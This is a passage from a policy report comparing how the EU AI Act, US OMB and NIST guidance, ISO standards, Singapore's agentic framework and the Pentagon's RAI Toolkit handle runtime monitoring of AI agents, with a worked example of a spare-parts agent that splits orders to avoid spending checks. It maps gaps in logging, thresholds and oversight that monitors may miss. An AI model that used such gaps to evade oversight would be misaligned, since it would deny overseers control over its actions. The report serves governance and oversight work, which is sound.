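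Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). Article 19 places a matching duty on the provider for logs under its own control (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

The words "under their control" limit which agent records must be kept. The company that provides an agent often rents the underlying model from another firm, which may hold the only full record of what the model received and produced. In that case, neither the agent's provider nor the bus company has to keep that record. Six months is also too short for a company that wants to compare this winter's job assignments with last winter's, because someone may have lawfully deleted the old logs. Storing logs longer has a drawback too, since they describe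 how individual mechanics work and EU data-protection law applies to them.

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the agent in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary lists this duty alongside following the instructions for use and ensuring competent human oversight. The deployer bases its monitoring on those instructions, so what it checks depends largely on their quality. Unless they tell the bus company which error rates to follow and how to read the logs, it could comply and still learn very little.

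Two further provisions bring the Act close to requiring runtime monitoring. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a human overseer can detect anomalies and stop it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone competent to that role. The Act therefore doesn't allow an agent that can be monitored but that nobody monitors, as the US military's "governable" principle arguably does. However, an overseer who reads through the week's assignments every Friday could claim to be monitoring the agent's operation, and nothing in the Act clearly contradicts that claim.

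When a deployer has reason to believe the system may present a risk even when used correctly, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Evidence for the steps before this response is often weaker. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It argues that real evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An inspector would want the same things, but Article 26 does not list them.

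The provider must run a post-market monitoring system across all its customers. Article 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan for High-Risk AI Systems*, requires it to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must be able to use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide the data, so a provider that needs the bus company's traces should write access to them into the contract.

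The provider's monitoring must follow a plan, which the original Act would have standardised. Before its amendment, the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026 through an implementing act, which is binding secondary legislation. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to adopt guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. A recital describes the template as voluntary. EU legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations, but the EU lost its best opportunity to specify what every plan must contain, such as a metric, a threshold and an interval.

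Finally, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. According to the wording that Blue Note Logic reproduces, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the agent had been giving worse jobs to mechanics of one ethnic group,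 the bus company would probably have to report it. It would not have to report three split gearbox orders, however much money they wasted.

If one company developed both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it and receives the provider's report, although the Omnibus makes exceptions for areas such as policing and product safety. If a small firm built the agent on a rented model, the report goes to a national authority. Companies under the AI Office also risk fines for more kinds of breach, because the Omnibus lets the office fine them for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions that are not on the Act's general list of finable duties.

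### When the European duties start

The dates below take account of the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Annex III covers the job-assigning agent.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires for a high-risk agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | Provider | Build in automatic event logs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Articles 19 and 26, retention | Provider and deployer | Keep logs under their own control for at least six months | Same dates |
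| Article 26, monitoring | Deployer | Monitor operation using the instructions; suspend use if a risk appears | Same dates |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably the later dates in practice |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | As for Article 72 |

The last two rows need explaining. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that both articles began to apply to providers of systems under Section A of Annex I on 2 August 2026. That is correct if only the dates are considered.

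But the two articles have almost nothing to apply to yet. The Omnibus postponed both Section 1, which has the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and Section 2, which has the requirements against which a provider would have to measure continued compliance. Article 111 also exempts operators from the Act for high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. The provider of a job-assigning agent launched in November 2026 would therefore have no duty to carry out post-market monitoring in the meantime. The guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before December 2027, which suggests that legislators expected the work to begin then. No court has ruled on the question, and a cautious provider might start earlier.

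Under Article 111, an agent that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could also stay outside the monitoring duties indefinitely, unless its provider intends it for public authorities, in which case provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. Few agents will keep this exemption for long if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, but it is unclear whether it does. A recital of the original Act equates significant change with "substantial modification", which means a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. However, an agent that went on sale before the deadline never had such an assessment.

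The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct monitoring rules. The Commission must instead write equivalents of Articles 19, 72 and 73 into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The Code of Practice for model developers

The part of the EU regime that covers the models agents run on already applies. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, have had to assess and mitigate those risks and to track and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

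Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter promise to conduct post-market monitoring to check whether a model's systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods including user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and privacy-preserving logs of users' interactions. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model for this purpose. Developers send the AI Office updated risk reports for their most capable models at least every six months. An initial incident report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

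These promises specify how often to monitor and how to respond more clearly than Article 72 does, but the Code focuses on harms at the scale of chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. A developer could keep every promise and never learn that a bus company's agent treats one mechanic unfairly. However, the developer would be better placed than any bus company to notice that hundreds of unrelated agents had begun to misbehave in the same week, after a model update. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity, so signing does not prove compliance.

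### What OMB requires of federal agencies

OMB's 2025 memorandum on the use of AI, known as M-25-21, takes a similar approach to the AI Act, with extra duties for uses that could do serious harm. The decisions that make AI "high-impact" are those with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
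- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property

OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as safety-critical functions of infrastructure, the movement of vehicles or robots that could seriously injure people, and patient diagnosis. An official who disagrees about a particular use must send written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a use keeps its label even if a human oversees the decision.

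Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. The memorandum's monitoring practice is already in effect because, unlike the AI Act, the memorandum has no long postponements. The practice requires traceability only "where possible", so a high-impact agent could be under review without leaving a usable trace.

Other clauses fill a few of the gaps in the monitoring practice. Before deployment, the agency must complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessment and procedures for reassessing after significant modifications. A significant modification is one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, which would plausibly cover a change of model. The agency must therefore set a reassessment interval, but nothing prevents it from choosing three years. It must also have a plan to discontinue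 high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level", though it decides what level is appropriate.

The Federation of American Scientists describes the memorandum's 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, as a government-wide framework with risk assessments, safeguards and clear waiver processes. M-24-10 was also stricter about human review. It required reviews, with renewed testing in real-world conditions, at least once a year and after significant modifications, whereas the 2025 version requires only "periodic" human review.

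An agency's chief AI officer can still grant waivers from the minimum practices, but must make the decision personally, report the waiver's scope and justification to OMB within 30 days, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must also publish a summary, to the extent that law and policy allow. Elements of the intelligence community are exempt from the minimum practices.

The memorandum applies to the military departments, which count as agencies, and excludes AI only when it is a component of a national security system. The statute defining those systems includes systems critical to military missions, but it leaves routine business applications, such as logistics, out of that category. An AI agent that handles spare parts on an Army depot's unclassified network may therefore fall under the civilian memorandum, which would require monitoring only if the agent were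 high-impact.

For the systems that it does exclude, OMB refers agencies to existing guidelines and names the Pentagon's Pathway and Directive 3000.09.

### The NIST framework and the ISO standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. It organises the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides each into numbered outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Several of them concern monitoring:

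- **Govern 1.5** calls for planned monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, with defined roles and a set frequency.
- **Measure 2.4** is the most direct, and covers the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components while in production.
- **Measure 3.1** asks for people and methods to track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks.
- **Manage 2.4** concerns the response. It calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to override or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.
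- **Manage 3.2** extends monitoring to pre-trained models, which matters for an agent that runs on someone else's.
- **Manage 4.1** asks for post-deployment monitoring plans that include user input, incident response, recovery and change management.

Together, these outcomes touch on five of the six questions, all but the one about records, which is more than most of the military texts do. They give no specific values, so "behaviour in production" could mean an agent's every tool call or its monthly forecast error, and an organisation that measures either can claim to have achieved Measure 2.4. NIST's companion Playbook adds suggested actions and documentation questions.

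ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. It is also voluntary, but a company can have an auditor certify it, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of purchase. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and evaluate. The clause therefore requires answers to questions close to the first four.

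The standard's annex adds controls on operation and logging. Under one, the organisation defines what the system's ongoing operation needs, including at least system and performance monitoring. Under another, it decides at which stages to record event logs, and records them at least while the system is in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. An auditor can check whether the organisation did what it wrote down, which isn't possible with the NIST framework alone, but an organisation that wrote down very little may pass.

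Other standards go into more detail. ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, includes continuous validation, in which an organisation keeps checking that a model still performs well as data and conditions change. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, became a draft international standard in 2025. It describes logging capabilities and an information model for events, the kind of detail that Article 12 lacks. European standards bodies have also been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. Legislators cited the late arrival of such standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which include the duty to keep logs.

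### Texts written for agents

The EU, OMB, NIST and ISO texts treat agents like any other AI system. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a framework specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It is voluntary and covers four areas: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users. The technical controls include monitoring, gradual rollout and continued testing after deployment.

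The framework advises an organisation to decide first whether it wants to intervene in real time, debug failures or audit past runs, because each purpose needs different logs. The organisation should prioritise monitoring high-risk actions, such as changing database records or moving money. It should then define what triggers an alert. The framework's examples include fixed thresholds (such as a number of repeated tool calls or an attempt at unauthorised access), statistical detection of unusual behaviour, and using one agent to monitor another. Each type of alert should have its own response. A minor alert can wait for later review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it.

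This advice applies easily to the parts agent. Placing an order moves money, so it deserves close attention, and the depot's program, which holds an order and alerts the officer, is the kind of response the framework calls for. No general text could sensibly set how many tool calls are too many or how quickly someone must answer an alert, but the framework makes clear that the organisation must set these limits.

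In a separate document with a similar name, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) present the outcome of a conference that Singapore organised in May. Their companion report on agents proposes ten principles, including auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility. They caution that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity and that those for multi-agent systems are still being researched. A regulator who wanted to require monitoring of delegation between agents would therefore have few established methods to cite.

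NIST has also begun work on agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents, including ways to limit and monitor their access to the systems around them. In February, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which raised the questions of how an agent can prove that it acts on a person's behalf and how organisations can keep tamper-proof records of its actions. Both questions are directly relevant to traces. For example, if the parts agent hands the purchase to a second agent, the log should still show which clerk's instruction authorised it.

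Another NIST project is adapting the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, with planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The catalogue includes the continuous-monitoring control with its "organization-defined" blanks, so the project is a natural place for NIST to suggest how organisations with agents should fill them in. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring methods, and they list logging across distributed infrastructure among the specific difficulties. None of these NIST projects requires anyone to monitor an agent.

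### The civilian texts against the six questions

| Text and status | What? | From which records? | Threshold? | How often? | By whom? | Response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding, mostly from December 2027 | Performance, risks, continued compliance | Automatic event logs; data from deployers | Legal definitions of "risk" and "serious incident"; none for performance drift | Throughout the lifetime, no interval | Provider and deployer | Suspend use; inform provider and authority; report within 2 to 15 days |
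| Code of Practice, 2025: voluntary route to binding duties | Systemic risks of the model | User feedback, incident reports, optional usage logs | Acceptance criteria that the developer sets | Continuing, with reports at least every six months for top models | Model developer, with outside evaluators | Mitigate; report incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| OMB memorandum, 2025: binding on agencies | Adverse impacts; changes in the system or its context | Traceability "where possible" | "Appropriate level", undefined | "Periodic", on the agency's schedule | The agency | Mitigate or discontinue |
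| NIST framework, 2023: voluntary | Functionality, behaviour, emergent risks | Not stated | Inconsistency with intended use | The organisation decides | Roles that the organisation assigns | Override, deactivate, recover |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023: voluntary, certifiable | System performance, plus what the organisation chooses | Event logs, at least during use | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | The organisation | Repair, update, correct |
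| Singapore's framework, 2026: voluntary | Agents' actions, the riskiest first | Logs suited to the purpose of monitoring | Alert thresholds, with examples but no values | Continuous | The organisation, with programs or other agents | Review later or halt, depending on the alert |

The records column is much fuller than it was for the military texts, mainly because the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 make logging a separate requirement. The organisation still chooses nearly all the thresholds.

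Only Singapore's framework names tool calls as something to monitor. The AI Act comes fairly close to covering delegation. According to the law firm CMS, Article 72 requires an analysis of "the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant, and one agent handing work to another is such an interaction. The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to "other devices and software", which would include a query to a warehouse database. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the analysis does not have to happen while the agent is running. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the types of system an assessment body may certify, but attaches no monitoring duty to it.

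OMB's memorandum, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 name no signal specific to agents. A careful organisation will include tool calls under "behaviour" or "events", but it could leave them out and still comply. Even Singapore's example of repeated tool calls would not catch the gearbox orders if the depot followed it literally, because three orders in an hour is normal for a parts agent and only their combined value reveals the split.

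## What do assessment worksheets ask about monitoring?

Most frameworks leave the organisation to set the threshold, the interval and the response, which it usually records on a worksheet. The US military's two main sets of worksheets are the Defense Innovation Unit's, published in 2021, and the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) released in November 2023. The toolkit covers monitoring at length, but a team can complete its monitoring item without giving a number. Civilian forms from NIST and the UK are shorter, and in one respect better, because they include a question about a limit beyond which somebody must act.

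### Who fills in the form, and what a bad answer does

Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) summarises for contractors the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which come with worksheets for the planning, development and deployment phases. Perez, reporting for the trade publication MeriTalk, lists predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis among the first projects to use them, so the spare-parts agent would have been a fairly typical case.

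The vendor, the military customer and the Defense Innovation Unit's program manager all have to answer questions on the worksheets. The Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates that each worksheet takes two to six hours, though this varies widely with the project's risk. The vendor's engineers supply much of the documentation. The Unit assigned each project a program manager, a technical expert and support from a team of technical and ethics specialists.

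Some vendors wrote too little in 2022, and the Unit can ask for more before it accepts a worksheet. Acceptance matters when a contract makes the guidelines compulsory, because it is usually the evidence that the vendor has complied. But revealing a serious problem doesn't stop anything by itself. The parts agent's provider could write "the agent sometimes splits orders, and we have no program to catch it" and still have an acceptable worksheet. The Unit describes the process as "focused less on compliance" than on bringing issues up for discussion, and it counts the process as successful once a team has documented its issues, even if nobody has resolved them.

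An honest answer can also lead the customer to end a project. Jared Dunnmon, then the Unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that some people who saw the work needed to maintain an AI system doubted that it was worth it. The Unit replied that they might be right. The customer made the decision in those cases, and no rule forced it.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's questions

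Early in a project, the worksheets ask what the task is, what its inputs and outputs are, where the data came from, who might be harmed and what benchmark the team will measure performance against. Dunnmon explained the benchmark partly as the way people do the job now, so it can give the team a defensible threshold for monitoring even if no one has thought about monitoring yet. Suppose the depot's clerks used to forecast demand with an average error of 11%. The agent beat them in testing, at 8%, but its 15% error in June is worse than the clerks' average.

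During development, the team writes and evaluates the software. The Unit says the team's answers about metrics can be short, but its plans for mitigating errors may need a lot of explanation. The evidence is largely descriptive. For example, when one vendor worried about exposing its algorithm, the Unit asked it to describe the metrics it used in training and deployment, and did not need the source code. That was a sensible compromise, though a description of a metric doesn't include the results.

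Dunnmon put the deployment questions like this:

- Is the team still modelling possible harms?
- Is it still monitoring the model?
- What is going right with the model, and what is going wrong?
- Has the environment changed so much that the assumptions behind the model no longer hold?

He added that a team has to keep doing this "every single day". The last question suits the parts agent well, because a team that took it seriously would look for changes such as reassigned part numbers. But a team could also answer "no significant changes" without having looked.

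A spokesperson for the Unit told VentureBeat that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" (*Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies*, 2021). They prescribe the subjects a team must discuss but are much less prescriptive about what counts as adequate monitoring. Dunnmon described them as guidelines based on the Unit's experience, "not as DoD policy".

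### Twelve prompts under "Perform Continuous Monitoring"

CDAO built its *RAI Toolkit* on these worksheets, NIST's framework, and other sources. The toolkit is a web form that covers a system from the first idea to retirement. CDAO recommends that teams return to the form throughout a project. Teams can export their answers as a PDF or a data file. The form's introduction doesn't mention a reviewer.

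Item 7.1, "Perform Continuous Monitoring of the System and its Use, Context, and Ecosystem", comes in the stage for systems in use. Its twelve prompts, slightly condensed, are these:

1. Implement continuous test and evaluation, support and monitoring so that the system keeps meeting its performance goals. Ensure that the task specification and data inputs remain valid, that the inputs stay secure, and that new data does not degrade the system.
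2. Establish procedures to monitor, and to mitigate, sources of drift, changes in operational context, and human deskilling, error and misuse.
3. Confirm that these procedures can detect and avoid unintended consequences.
4. Establish procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.
5. Ensure that incremental training processes and plans are in place.
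6. Establish procedures for continuous monitoring of harms, opportunities and impacts, with assessments on a regular schedule.
7. Establish procedures to monitor for unintended or novel uses.
8. Establish procedures for rolling out updates. Will this involve risky downtime?
9. Continue to collect metrics of trust and assurance.
10. Is there a plan to update the assessments after new functions, new training data, drift, new risks or changes in the wider world?
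11. Will the team monitor new technology that could improve the system or be combined with it for other purposes?
12. Will the team monitor legal, ethical and policy developments?

Prompt 2 alone covers both drift in the data and the loss of skill among the people who work with the system. Few of the policies behind the toolkit mention the loss of skill. The prompt should lead the team to consider the risk that the depot's clerks forget how to forecast demand, leaving nobody to notice when the agent gets it wrong.

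The wording of the prompts is less helpful. The first nine begin with an instruction, which a team can answer by writing that it has complied. The last three are yes-or-no questions. Five prompts (2, 4, 6, 7 and 8) are instructions to establish procedures, so a team can satisfy them with a document that nobody has yet put into practice.

Prompt 3 is the most demanding if a team reads it strictly. Prompts 3 and 4 together adapt the wording of the "governable" principle, but prompt 3 adds that the monitoring procedures themselves must detect the unintended consequences. CDAO evidently took the principle to involve monitoring, although a toolkit cannot settle what the principle requires. The word "confirm" also suggests a test, and the obvious way to test whether a monitor catches split orders is to plant some and see whether it raises an alarm. But a team could also tick off the prompt after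 only discussing the matter and feeling satisfied.

None of the twelve prompts asks which records the monitoring will use or what value of a metric should trigger a response. They describe the frequency of monitoring as "continuous" or "on a regular schedule". Oddly, the form is stricter about retirement. Item 7.3 calls for a plan that contains conditions under which the team will automatically retire the system, but item 7.1 doesn't ask what should trigger a response to everyday problems.

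According to a note in Prompt 10, a substantial change to an autonomous weapon can restart the senior review under Directive 3000.09. A team that monitors for drift may therefore also discover that its approval no longer covers the system.

### Baselines, names and money elsewhere in the toolkit

Other parts of the toolkit fill some of the gaps. Before development, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks how the team will establish baseline metrics, how it will detect errors, and whether every requirement has "benchmarks of success and failure". The team must repeat earlier stages if it has not dealt sufficiently with its own written concerns, but the team itself judges whether it has. A team that answered these questions well would have a baseline and perhaps a threshold by the time the system entered use, though item 7.1 does not refer back to the questions.

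A separate questionnaire covers responsibilities, and it is the best part of the toolkit for finding out who monitors. CDAO asks who monitors for misuse, who tracks changes in the deployment context, who watches for declining ability among users, who sorts incoming concerns and incidents, and who decides to deactivate the system. It also asks the team to define standard procedures for post-deployment monitoring, name who will carry them out, and explain its plans for government or third-party audits. For the depot, "the logistics officer on duty" would be a proper answer to the question about deactivation, but "the program office" would be a poor one because the office may be unstaffed at night.

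One group of questions covers the system only "while in development". These questions ask whether a specific person has the authority to correct the system and "full visibility" of its inputs, outputs and evaluation metrics. Someone investigating split orders would need that visibility, but no question in the questionnaire covers whether anyone keeps it once the agent starts spending money.

At the acquisition stage, CDAO asks whether the team and the vendor have budgeted for responsible-AI work, including "continuous monitoring" and "routine system (and component) auditing". This question addresses a real weakness, since the Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022 that military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. It also comes while the buyer can still change the price and the terms. However, "yes" is an acceptable answer regardless of the amount budgeted. CDAO also asks whether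 the acquisition requirements cover access to data and access for model auditing, and whether the buyer and supplier have agreed who is responsible when an externally procured system fails.

### The generative-AI version, and who maintains the toolkit

In December 2024, CDAO launched a second version of its toolkit for generative AI, the kind of model most current agents run on. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new version shares the original's structure and much of its content. It adds new or modified questions, 33 more tools, and a screening guide to help users decide whether generative AI suits their problem. The announcement doesn't mention agents.

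CDAO promised to update the new version regularly and to merge its contents into the original web form "in the near future". Item 7.1 on the web form has no wording specific to generative AI and, apart from its heading, closely matches the older reference text. If the merger took place, it does not seem to have changed the monitoring item.

The toolkit is still online, but the evidence that anyone is improving it is weak. CDAO described the 2023 release as a minimum viable product, a basic first version to build on. Its Responsible AI Division was to oversee the improvements, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Accomplishes Key Deliverable of Responsible AI Strategy With Toolkit* (2023). Budget text republished in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer CDAO Activities* lists several pilots and validation exercises for the toolkit as objectives for fiscal years 2025 and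 2026. In August 2025, the Department moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under its research and engineering branch, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the division in October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Three people could keep a web page running, but they would probably struggle to rewrite it for agents while also supporting the rest of the Department.

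### Civilian forms

NIST describes the Playbook that accompanies its AI framework as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations can use as much or as little of it as they like. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the questions below may change.

Some worksheet questions are more specific than anything in item 7.1. NIST's *Measure* suggests that organisations document how they will monitor accuracy and other metrics after deployment, and includes the question "How much distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable?" To answer that properly, a team has to give a limit or admit that it has none, rather than just promise to monitor. Another question is what interval between checks is appropriate for the system's purpose.

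Unfortunately, the questions are scattered. The one about acceptable drift is under Measure 2.3, on performance in conditions similar to deployment, and the one about intervals is under several outcomes on testing. An organisation that read only the page on Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring in production, would miss the two questions it most needed. That page does give good technical advice, such as comparing production metrics with test results, using control limits (boundaries on normal variation) to detect anomalies, and checking that alerts are in place. Elsewhere, the Playbook suggests defining in advance what happens after an alert, such as requesting human review or warning the people who rely on the system's output.

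The Alan Turing Institute's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet* (2025), which the institute developed with UK Ministry of Justice staff, contains a form with 17 yes-or-no questions under five headings: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. Team members can divide the sections among themselves, and must give a justification or evidence for each answer. The completed form is a "formal checkpoint" and a record for later stages and for stakeholders. The booklet specifies no consequence for answering "no", and says the assessment is not meant to hinder innovation.

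The form asks whether an accountable party monitors changes in key performance indicators, and whether there is an escalation and intervention process "if key indicators fall outside of a pre-defined threshold". A team that has never chosen a threshold can't honestly answer yes, and the evidence requirement gives it a reason to write the value down. The first question on the form is less useful because it asks whether the team is "confident in its ability to monitor" the model if external conditions change, and some teams are confident regardless of their ability.

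Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put into production an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as decisions on benefits. Their answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the government's directive requires. Departments also state on the form whether an audit trail will record the system's recommendations or decisions and whether they will keep a log of changes. But the score reflects expected impact, and planned safeguards can lower it before anyone has used them. The spare-parts agent would probably fall outside the Canadian rules because it doesn't make decisions about people.

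### Two answers for the spare-parts agent

Suppose the depot's team reaches item 7.1 on a Thursday afternoon. It could write:

"The program office will continuously monitor the agent for drift, misuse and unintended behaviour, and has established procedures to deactivate it if necessary."

This sentence addresses most of the prompts about the system itself in the toolkit's own terms, and it may be sincere. But if the gearbox orders were discovered next spring, an inspector could not use the sentence to decide whether the depot had done what it promised.

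The table below gives answers that an inspector could test. The values are illustrative, and another depot might reasonably choose others.

| Prompt | A checkable answer | How an inspector would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, performance goals | On the first working day of each month, an analyst compares forecasts with the parts that mechanics drew. If the average error exceeds 12%, an officer approves every order until the analyst finds the cause. | Recalculate one month's error from stock records, then look for the approvals. |
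| 2, error and misuse | Before each order goes out, a program adds up the last 24 hours of orders to that supplier. If the total exceeds $10,000, the program holds the order and alerts the duty officer. | Add up the supplier's invoices and look for totals above $10,000 that no officer approved. |
| 3, detection | Each quarter, an analyst makes a test copy of the agent place three $9,000 orders with a dummy supplier, and records whether the program holds the second. | Read the results, or repeat the drill. |
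| 4, deactivation | The duty officer can suspend the agent's purchasing account, and must do so within 15 minutes of a confirmed fault. Clerks then order by hand. | Compare the times of confirmed faults and suspensions. |
| 7, novel uses | Every Friday, an analyst reads 20 instructions chosen at random from that week's runs, and reports any that do not concern stock. | Draw another sample from the same week. |
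| 10, changes | No new model places real orders until it has repeated 200 past cases and the team has recorded its error. | Match the model versions in the traces with the dates of the test reports. |

The invoices in the second row are important because they come from outside the agent. An inspector who relied only on the monitoring program's own log would miss any orders that the program failed to detect because of a fault.

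A checkable answer can still be weak. If 5% of a week's instructions misuse the agent, a random sample of 20 has only about a two-in-three chance of containing any of them. But a reader of the form can calculate that and ask for a bigger sample, which they couldn't do if the answer were just "continuously monitor".

The second set of answers takes far more work. Someone has to build the program that holds orders, keep the traces, run the drills and set aside an analyst's time every Friday. The first answer takes a minute to write, so a team under pressure to field its agent has good reason to prefer it, and nothing in item 7.1 discourages that choice.

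### Tool calls, memory and delegation

The toolkit dates from 2023, and its monitoring item, 7.1, fits a system that takes in data and produces outputs for people to use. An agent also takes actions, stores information for later use and delegates work to others. Item 7.1 has no prompt on any of these, though a careful team could interpret some of its wording broadly enough to cover them.

Tool calls are the most serious omission. Prompt 1 covers the validity of data inputs, which would include replies from the warehouse databases, but it covers the orders the agent sends out only so far as they affect "performance goals". The questionnaire on responsibilities covers who has access to the data and the models and who manages access controls, but these questions are mainly about people's access to the system. For an agent, the team must also ask what the system itself has access to. A team could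 complete the monitoring item and the questionnaire without mentioning that the parts agent can spend $10,000 at a time.

The existing wording comes closer to covering memory. Under prompt 1, the team should guard against "new data" that could degrade the system, and the agent's stored note that a supplier is unreliable arguably counts. Prompt 10 is less helpful because it lists only new functions, new training data and drift as reasons to update the assessments. A one-line note is clearly not a new function or new training data, and though it may cause drift, somebody has to notice the drift before it can prompt an update. A prompt written for agents would cover what the agent can store between runs, who can read and delete it, and whether the team tests the agent with its accumulated notes or only in a clean state.

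Delegation is harder still. Suppose the parts agent asks a second agent, run by a freight company, to arrange delivery, and the second agent books an expensive overnight flight for a pallet of seat covers. The acquisition stage asks who is accountable when an externally procured system fails. That helps if the depot bought the freight agent, but the parts agent may simply have found the service and used it. The NIST Playbook does slightly better because it suggests monitoring third-party tools and resources and mentions interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk. Neither form asks whether the depot can trace a booking back through both agents to the clerk who gave the original instruction.

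### Should the prompts stay open?

There is a good case for open prompts, because the Defense Innovation Unit used the same worksheets for health prediction and for underwater vehicles, and no single error rate or checking interval could suit both. The US General Services Administration makes a similar argument about its own questions for AI teams, noting that projects differ and that the questions are not official standards and are meant to "foster discussions". Such discussions are useful because, as Dunnmon observed, a customer and a vendor can understand the same request differently. A worksheet makes them compare their interpretations before the contract is finished.

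Perhaps the better argument against using the form to approve or reject projects is that vendors may answer less truthfully than if it were only used to start a discussion. The Unit wants vendors to report vulnerabilities without fear of legal or contractual trouble. If admitting that a monitor doesn't exist could end the project, the next vendor will describe its monitor in favourable but vague terms.

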